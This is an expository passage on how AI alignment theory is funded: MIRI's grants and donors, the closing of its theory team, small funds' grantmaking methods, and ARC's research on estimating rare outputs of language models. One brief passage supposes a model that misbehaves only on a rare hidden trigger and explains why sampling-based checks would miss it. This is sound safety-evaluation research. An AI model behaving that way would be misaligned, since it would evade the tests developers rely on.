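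Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it found it hard to judge the right size for these grants and did not think it was giving the organisations enough oversight, considering how much of their money it provided. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations. Some of MIRI's other donors may therefore have been relying on Open Philanthropy rather than providing an independent check.

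MIRI (2019) announced in April that the committee's first round had given it $2,112,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. The foundation added $540,000 in November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the new total of $2,652,500 and says only that the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements determined the amount.

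In April 2020, MIRI received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, $7,703,750 over two years. Together with the rest of the 2019 funding, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 by its own estimate (MIRI, 2020). The foundation's usual limit was half. About $1.46 million of the grant was originally going to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. The foundation later decided against the partnership, and other funders covered his share.

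The four general support grants from 2016 to 2020 totaled $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy published its most detailed assessment with the smallest of them. By 2020, the public could see how the foundation set the amount but not what the committee's members thought of MIRI's recent research. The foundation disbanded the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two in-house teams.

### Small donors and cryptocurrency

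MIRI also asked the public for money, usually once a year. Results from four of its fundraisers show how much the totals varied.

| Fundraiser | Donors | Amount given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 251 | $589,248 |
| 2017 | 358 | $2,504,625 |
| 2018 | 345 | $946,981 |
| 2025 | about 350 | $1,802,437, before matching funds |

The 2016 campaign fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, though gifts in November and December made up the difference (MIRI, 2016). A year later, MIRI raised twice its highest target. The number of donors grew by less than half, but the amount raised more than quadrupled, largely because of a boom in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 66% of the money was in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $763,970, and Christian Calderon gave $367,575. The 75 people who gave between $500 and $5,000 contributed $113,556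 in total, less than 5% of the money.

MIRI's 2018 fundraiser brought in 62% less than the previous year's, from almost the same number of donors (MIRI, 2018). MIRI had just announced that it would keep most of its new research private, and this may have put some donors off. But cryptocurrency prices had collapsed that year, which could explain the drop by itself.

The biggest gifts came from two people. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in May 2017 and, in 2021, tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the 2021 gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) adds that Buterin unexpectedly gave $4,378,159 in May 2021.

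These two donations came to nearly $20 million, more than all four Open Philanthropy grants combined. MIRI's largest supporter was not a foundation. Neither donor published an assessment comparable to the 2016 review or had to persuade a panel. The donations also make it harder to judge what difference Open Philanthropy's later grants made. Without Open Philanthropy, MIRI would have had a much smaller team in 2020, but by the middle of 2021 it could have paid for several years of research from these two gifts alone.

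### What the grants paid for

MIRI released logical induction in September 2016, before the larger grants, so they rewarded the result rather than funding it. MIRI called it the biggest news of its year, and it was soon discussed on two widely read blogs, Shtetl-Optimized and The n-Category Café. Soares thought it gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full account of such reasoning. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, remarked that the group had been very excited about a result with only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had tried to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

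Since then, researchers have used logical induction mostly to develop more theory. In 2020, Abram Demski, a member of MIRI's agent foundations team, wrote *Radical Probabilism*, an essay that partly explains logical induction. He argued that logical induction pointed to an important change in how the team thought about belief. Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016, published related work with Alex Appel in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Kosoy and Appel also developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. One of its aims is to combine learning from experience with logical deduction.

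But most of MIRI's effort went elsewhere. In early 2017, before the larger grants, it had begun a new programme that involved writing software. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that the researchers wanted a new basis for powerful AI, one whose workings people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks. The theory had needed an unusual kind of mathematician who was hard to find, but the new programme could also use good engineers from many backgrounds, so MIRI could turn extra money into research more easily. Soares wrote that MIRI's recent financial success had allowed it to pursue the new directions as well as the old ones.

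He also announced that MIRI would keep its results private by default. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most would remain "internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful, at least as an experiment others could learn from.

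The policy made MIRI even harder to assess from outside. Reviewers in 2016 could read its papers and disagree about their importance, but now they often had no papers to read. Donors had to judge MIRI by its earlier results, its public work or their trust in its staff. Demski, who stayed until 2024, came to think that secrecy had slowed the research considerably by depriving researchers of feedback, though he said some at MIRI disagreed.

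One expert's praise for logical induction had helped MIRI win the 2017 grant, but because the grant was general support, MIRI could spend it on a different, private programme. A grant tied to the theory would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped MIRI from pursuing what its leaders then considered their best idea. The same freedom had earlier allowed logical induction to grow out of a grant for something else.

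MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) reported limited progress on the research directions MIRI had started in 2017. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not tell whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some of the project's staff left. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, compared with a budget of about $2 million in 2016.

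The failure MIRI reported was in its newer programme, not in logical induction, and its agent foundations researchers continued their work. The failure does not show that Open Philanthropy was wrong to make the grants, since a funder that backs long shots should expect most of them to fail. MIRI was willing to report the failure even though outsiders could not have detected it.

### Closing the team with money in the bank

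MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it turned towards policy and public communication. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The reaction to ChatGPT had made government action seem more likely, so MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Research remained one of its three objectives, but probably a lower priority than the other two.

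In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. The team included Scott Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time.

There is strong evidence that this was a strategic decision and not a response to a shortage of money. MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million at the end of that year, enough for just over two years. It had earlier expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending by then, but even that would have left it far from a financial crisis. It had not needed a fundraiser since 2019, and it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and more in 2025 as it hired people for communications and governance research.

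MIRI's leaders also considered letting the theorists become an independent group under MIRI's legal and administrative umbrella, with separate funds restricted to their work, but decided against it. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, an employee explained that the leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it was good that the research existed.

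One commenter there disputed the reasoning, arguing that a pause in AI development is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems it thought somebody had to solve. Another first considered the closure a serious mistake but changed their mind after talking to the team. They thought independent theorists could set their own agenda and would not be stuck in an organisation that had lost faith in their work. A third thought the theorists might also find it easier to raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

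Abram Demski and his colleagues now had to find their own funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process, followed by grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time that year. He planned to continue working on agent foundations, especially the question of when one intelligent system can trust another.

Soares and Yudkowsky had ended up close to one of Open Philanthropy's 2016 conclusions, that the theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. But Dewey had favoured other alignment research instead, whereas MIRI's leaders thought all of it was moving too slowly. The theory's sponsors had decided that its answers would come too late, although it had not failed mathematically and nobody had shown that its questions were irrelevant.

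In 2025, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million and finish the year with $10 million in reserve, before counting new donations. That year, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. For 2026, MIRI (2025) projected a budget of around $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research money was mainly for governance questions, such as how countries could verify an agreement to stop. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

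MIRI had not been sure that donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its new work. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, had a target of $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Previous donors supplied 62% of the individual donations, so evidently many of them had accepted the change.

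MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later and much larger gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy made to MIRI while MIRI had a theory team.

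## Small funds and grants to individual researchers

The theorists who left MIRI in June 2024 needed funding that did not go through an institute. A few private funds provide it. The two most important for this research are the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from many donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

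At the Long-Term Future Fund, a handful of managers read the applications and decide which to fund. In early 2021 there were three regular managers, Asya Bergal, Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka, and three guest managers serving on a trial basis. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists the 27 grants they had made since November, which totaled $1,650,795 and had a median of $42,000. The largest, $250,000, paid for a doctorate. David Reber received one of the smallest, $3,273, to extend a theoretical model of a cautious agent that Hutter had helped to develop.

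John Wentworth, an independent researcher, received $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that very different minds studying the same world will settle on the same high-level concepts. If true, this would make it easier to explain to an AI what people care about. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. The managers thought his published work had already influenced leading safety researchers.

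Adam Shimi was a riskier choice. He had finished a doctorate in distributed computing in 2020 and asked for $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, including an attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but thought the attempt could expose hidden assumptions. He usually set a high bar for independent researchers because he thought it hard to be productive alone, but he was reassured that Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Hubinger was also a guest manager and took no part in the vote. Gleave did not know distributed computing well enough to judge Shimi's earlier papers, so he relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI.

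Gleave worried about adverse selection when students asked the fund to pay for a doctorate. Most good students can get money elsewhere, so a small fund's applicants are disproportionately those whom other funders have turned down. The same worry applies to theorists outside universities, although many of them work on problems that other funders never considered.

The fund quickly outgrew its small donors. In *December 2021*, Bergal expected to rely mainly on larger funders from then on, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for this kind of work fell. The managers raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022. By their own scores, it would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

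In July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about what it had been spending each month that spring. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. The median applicant had previously heard back in 29 days, but at least one who applied that April was still waiting four months later. The fund wanted to raise $10 million for the following year, and Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

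### Dividing a budget $1,000 at a time

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes decisions through a more unusual method, the “S-process”, which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed together. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the “S” stands for simulation.

Tallinn first chooses several people as "recommenders", who read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. In the 2021 version, the recommender specified the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. Recommenders cannot value a later dollar more than an earlier one. They then meet several times to discuss their disagreements, and revise their curves.

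Tallinn draws similar curves showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. The program then assigns $1,000 to the recommender whose next dollar he values most, and passes it to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. It updates all the curves and repeats these steps until the budget runs out. Tallinn can adjust the results and has the final say.

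Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $120,000 to divide between a training course, a laboratory and a theorist. For simplicity, the program hands out $20,000 at a time. Ana and Ben value each successive $20,000 as follows.

| Recommender and applicant | First $20,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: course | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana: laboratory | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ana: theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
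| Ben: course | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben: laboratory | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: theorist | 10 | 7 | 5 |

If the donor trusts them equally, they take turns. Ana starts with the course (10), and Ben chooses the theorist (10). Ana then chooses the laboratory (9), since a second payment to the course is worth only 8 to her. Ben chooses the theorist again (7), Ana returns to the course (8), and Ben gives his last $20,000 to the theorist (5). The theorist, whom Ana considers worthless, ends up with $60,000, half the money, while the course gets $40,000 and the laboratory $20,000.

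Averaging the two sets of values before spending anything would change the allocation. The theorist's first $20,000 would be worth 5 and the second 3.5. The six most valuable payments would then total $60,000 for the course, $40,000 for the laboratory and only $20,000 for the theorist.

The donor's weights also affect the size of the grants. If Ana gets two turns for each of Ben's, all three applicants receive $40,000. The applicant Ben is enthusiastic about still gets a grant, but a smaller one. In one 2021 round, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

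The method can disadvantage people who need little money. In 2021, the software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line. If a recommender has enough money to fund everyone until the next dollar is worth half as much as the first, an institute that could use $1 million gets $500,000, and a theorist who needs $100,000 to live on gets $50,000. Recommenders can change the curve to correct for this, but an applicant still does better by having a plausible use for more money.

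### One panel's favourite

Sam Eisenstat's grants show how much the choice of recommenders can matter. Eisenstat leads a two-person research project in agent foundations, hosted partly by MIRI. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a main group of six recommenders and two groups of three, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. It also used a "synthetic mean recommender", an imaginary judge whose values are the average of everyone's. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows $103,000 for Eisenstat from the freedom group and nothing from the other two groups or the synthetic recommender.

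A year later, the fund recommended $593,000 for the same project, including $251,000 from the main group. The fund had more money to give by then, and Eisenstat may have asked for more or had better results. But none of the main group's publicly named members had served in it the year before, and they included Soares and Bourgon of MIRI. Recommenders cannot fund applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest, and the published figures do not show which members supported Eisenstat. A theorist's income can therefore change greatly from year to year for reasons that may have little to do with the research.

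The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individuals make quick grant decisions alone. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes about 20 volunteers who shared a budget of roughly $10 million for "speculation grants". Each volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the recommenders later value that volunteer's grants. This discourages careless choices, but it also rewards volunteers for guessing what the recommenders will like.

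The volunteers sometimes approve much more money than the panel later recommends. In 2025, they approved a speculation grant of $235,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which is looking for a mathematical basis for ethics, and the panel later recommended $85,000. When the speculation grant is larger, the applicant keeps all of it.

### Demski, Garrabrant and Kosoy

A month after MIRI closed his team, Abram Demski had no grant. In August 2024, he opened a Patreon page where readers could support his work directly. He did not expect it to become his main income, but thought it would be much nicer to have many supporters who valued his research than to keep justifying it in grant applications. One reader advised him to remove the cheapest options so that those on the first page would start at $50.

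Demski's funding improved in 2025. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he reports that he obtained funding that year for 2025 and 2026, and was seeking money for 2027 on Manifund, a website where donors can choose projects to support. He doesn't give the amounts. His mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist at the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research in 2025 but didn't name the researchers, so it is unclear how much, if any, went to him.

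Demski still uses logical induction. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, then asks when the first should trust the second. In spring 2025, he led a project on trust with four mentees at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote his paper *Understanding Trust* with him, according to the *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

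That paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. This is more realistic, since an agent can damage itself by accident, but Demski considers it only an incremental improvement. He wrote both papers for ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research. This is a respectable amount of work for one person over a couple of years, though not on the scale of the 2016 result.

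Scott Garrabrant is not among the recipients that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for 2024 or 2025. He did his best-known work, including logical induction, as a MIRI employee, so MIRI's general donors paid for it. He may have received other funding since, but public records of funding for individual theorists are incomplete. Private donors need not publish their gifts, and even the Long-Term Future Fund lets recipients stay out of its reports. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 recipients did so, with grants worth $1.41 million in total.

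Vanessa Kosoy's case is better documented. Learning theorists prove limits on how much worse a learning system will do than one that understood its surroundings from the start. Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme aims to extend such theorems to very capable agents and to prove when such an agent will serve its user's interests. The programme includes infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel.

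MIRI used to fund the programme. Kosoy and Appel now work as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). The fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025, which would hardly pay two experienced researchers for a year at Silicon Valley rates. ARIA, a British public research agency, has also supported the programme. Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the freedom group in 2024 and 2025, thought the work deserved to continue "even if the progress isn't what one might hope".

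### How much went to theory

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations totaling $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Seven of the recommendations were for agent foundations or closely related theory.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
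| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
| CORAL (Kosoy and Appel) | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |

Together they total $1.67 million, or about 5% of the round. Adding the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and the Topos Institute, which applies mathematics to AI alignment among other things, would bring the share to just under 6%. Only part of this money supports research on logical uncertainty. Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, for example, deals with a different problem.

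Theory lost out to other AI work rather than to other causes. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculated that 86% of the fund's money went to AI, but much of that was for policy, public communication and testing existing models. MIRI, which by then mostly campaigned for an international halt, was recommended for up to $1,607,000, almost as much as all seven theory projects combined.

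Still, this was a large increase for the theorists. Of the recipients in the table, only Eisenstat was on the 2024 list, with about half a percent of that year's money. The increase is probably partly due to MIRI closing its team, which pushed some researchers to apply for grants themselves.

The theorists' support in 2025 also extended beyond a single enthusiast. The seven projects received about 4% of the money that the main group directed, 5% of the freedom group's and nearly 10% of the synthetic mean recommender's, but nothing from the fairness group. The synthetic mean recommender's share suggests that the theorists would have received something even if the fund had relied on averages. It doesn't show that most recommenders liked the theory, because a few very high values can pull up an average.

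The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* offered $10 million to $20 million through the main group, again with six recommenders. Applications closed on 22 April, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September. It set aside none of the main budget for theory, so theorists had to compete with all other applicants.

### Quick money and thin review

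These funds will pay for work that a science agency would find very difficult to approve. Wentworth did not need a university post, and Shimi did not have to promise a result that Gleave expected him to reach. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) supports funding agent foundations for a reason similar to Open Philanthropy's in 2017. He thinks AI will probably develop from today's language models and that work on the theory will typically make too little progress to matter. But few people work on it and success would be extremely valuable, so he thinks it is "still worth taking a shot".

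However, the judges often know little about the mathematics. Mowshowitz was highly confident in CORAL as a place to donate, but wrote that he had decided not to spend the time needed to study its theoretical questions. He warned readers that he had relied substantially on rules of thumb because he could not seriously investigate every promising application. Open Philanthropy had asked a dozen people to read MIRI's papers before giving it $500,000, whereas Eisenstat's project received a larger recommendation in 2025 through a process that required no outside review of the project's proofs.

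Recommenders partly make up for this by asking people they trust. When Mowshowitz assessed Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training, he cited praise from Wentworth and Kosoy, who also received grants in that round. A small group of people who share assumptions and funders can keep an unpromising theory going for a long time, though Wentworth and Kosoy may well be among the best judges of such work, and academic reviewers also assess their colleagues. The fund does let recommenders publicly reject a grant they disagree with. Two recommendations on the 2025 list drew such objections, but neither was for theory.

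Theorists may need years to find out whether an idea works, but most of these awards support them for only a year or two. Mowshowitz argues that having to apply repeatedly distracts people and pushes them towards work that is easy to explain. He recommends unconditional grants to individuals with a strong record, which would be closer to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's approach. Such grants would help Demski or Kosoy more than a newcomer.

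Low pay also makes a career in independent theory hard to sustain. The Long-Term Future Fund has commonly offered new recipients about 70% of what they could earn in industry. A young mathematician who accepts this also gives up security and may have no employer to return to when the grant ends. Some people will accept these terms because they care about the problem, but others who are equally able will go to an AI company.

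Tallinn provided all the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2024 and 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set up the fund largely to have others make his donation decisions, so that people he met would stop asking him for money. But he still chooses the recommenders and decides how much to trust each one. In 2025, the fund began offering to match outside donations, partly to bring in other donors, but none of the seven theory recommendations included a matching offer.

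The two funds are also not fully independent. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for up to $1.5 million to cover a shortfall. It also arranged to recover up to $120,000 of a grant to David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge if the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported him. Open Philanthropy paid for almost half of the Long-Term Future Fund's work in 2022, so a theorist with grants from both funds could still depend largely on the wealth of Tallinn and Moskovitz.

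## The Alignment Research Center and probabilities for neural networks

Demski and Kosoy study idealised agents, while Paul Christiano applied similar ideas about uncertainty to the neural networks that companies already train. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work. In 2016, he tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers about MIRI's theory.

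Suppose a company runs a new model on 10,000 random inputs before release and sees no catastrophic behaviour. The test can't distinguish a true rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion, and the difference matters if millions of people will use the model. The model's weights and the range of possible inputs already determine the rate, just as the definition of pi determines its digits, but running every input would take far too long. ARC hopes to estimate such rates by analysing the model's internal calculations.

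### Independent until someone finds a link

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the observation that mathematicians often estimate the chance that two things are both true by multiplying their separate chances, unless they know of some way the two are related.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 9 near 10,000. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about 1 in 85 numbers near 10,000 would begin a pair, and the expected number of pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 would be slightly more than one.

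But they are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 pulls it down again. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 escapes only half the time, and the estimate needs multiplying by

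(1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

The same reasoning for 5 gives a factor of 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer and closer to 1. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%. There are four pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, more than the corrected estimate of 1.6, but the difference could easily be chance.

A correction can sometimes reduce an estimate to zero. The first estimate of the chance that x and x + 1 are both prime is the same as for twin primes. But one of the two numbers must be even, so the corrected estimate is zero for every x above 2.

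A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, which it would revise as people supplied more arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, returns no result until it receives a proof.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and irrelevant arguments should make no difference. These requirements rule out some simple estimators, such as one that takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values proved possible. If A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nothing else can be proved about them, this estimator values each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2. Those estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator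 with all six properties.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because even a valid argument can make it less accurate. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, a sensible first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the first guess was closer.

To get nearer to computing, they proposed studying circuits of simple logical gates. One of their examples has three inputs and a final gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating all the gates as independent gives each earlier gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so the estimate for the final gate is

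3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true figure is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and so tend to give the same output. A better estimator would accept an argument that showed this correlation. Neural networks also reuse their intermediate results, on a much larger scale.

### How this differs from logical induction

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators both assign probabilities to facts that take too much computation to work out, but a logical inductor learns from experience. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above until similar arguments had made good predictions. A heuristic estimator should change its estimate immediately. It could also give the distant digit of pi a 1/10 chance of being a 7 from the start, because it has no reason to favour any digit.

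The estimator's probabilities also mean less than they seem to, because they allow for chance but not for an argument that everyone has overlooked. For example, the presumption of independence gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, until someone points out that one of every two consecutive integers is even. This limitation is tolerable in number theory, where thousands of people have looked for such arguments. It would be much more worrying if a company relied on an estimate that its model would cause a catastrophe once in a trillion uses.

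*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If new arguments would predictably raise an estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher.

### Rare words from small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports ARC's tests of the approach on real but tiny language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or scraps of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of string to establish the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in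 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods being tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, sample those inputs more often, and reduce their weight to compensate. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each sample gets a thousandth of the normal weight.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. It records the model's internal state just before the output for many random inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 real states yield over 4 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate very small probabilities.

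All three methods beat ordinary random sampling, and both kinds of importance sampling also beat the method based on independence. A fourth method, a simple baseline, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop the method that performed worse. Importance sampling works only if it can find an input that triggers the behaviour, and this may be impossible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes the hash function SHA-256 produce a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A model that misbehaved only in response to a rare signal might present the same difficulty. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated rate of misbehaviour. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the existing practice of finding bad cases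 and training on them, whereas an estimate that needed no bad cases would offer something new.

These are reasons to look for a better method, but the experiment did not produce one. It was also limited to single tokens, which a developer could block, and to inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. But it turned a philosophical idea into a task with a score, and a British public call for alignment research later cited it.

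University researchers have since taken up the task. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that uncorrelated parts need not be independent. For instance, a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though the number determines the square. They found that Wu and Hilton's method tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Their own method drops the assumption of independence and estimates a rare event's probability in stages. If a tenth of the cases pass each of nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion.

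When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest rival on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because its errors were overestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer that method. Parulekar and Liu also criticised Wu and Hilton for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real user would not have.

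### Must every surprise have a reason?

ARC's plan assumes that if a network does something that would be very unlikely by chance, its structure should contain an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. In February 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a conjecture precise enough to be disproved if it is false.

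The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits without losing information. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases is about 1,024. The chance of having none is about e^−1024, which is less than 10^−400.

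Some circuits do have the property, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that will accept any circuit with the property if it receives the right explanation, which need not be very long. The program will reject 99% of random circuits, whatever explanation it receives. The conjecture allows the other 1% because a checker that never accepted a circuit without the property would imply that NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most experts believe is false.

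ARC wrote that it may lose faith that neural networks can be explained in the way it needs, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. This gives funders a test that MIRI's theory lacked in 2016. However, ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, so there may never be a proof to support the programme.

Random circuits are also very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) narrowed the gap in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* by working out when an untrained network with random weights behaves like a random function. They tracked how the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs changes from layer to layer. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the correlation rises towards 1, so the network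 responds almost identically to different inputs. With tanh, another common activation function, it shrinks towards 0.

They showed that whether a network's outputs are nearly independent depends on the activation function's average value on normally distributed inputs. If that average is zero and the function is not a straight line, outputs become nearly independent in deep networks that are wide enough. Subtracting a constant from ReLU is enough to make its average zero. They proposed using such networks in place of reversible circuits and defined a new coincidence, in which none of a given set of inputs produces an output whose numbers are all negative. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and it sets up a version of the conjecture for neural networks but does not settle it.

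### Competing with random samples

During 2025, ARC adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. It had previously organised its work around "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the earlier idea made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models.

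ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the attraction with a simple case. Suppose a program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

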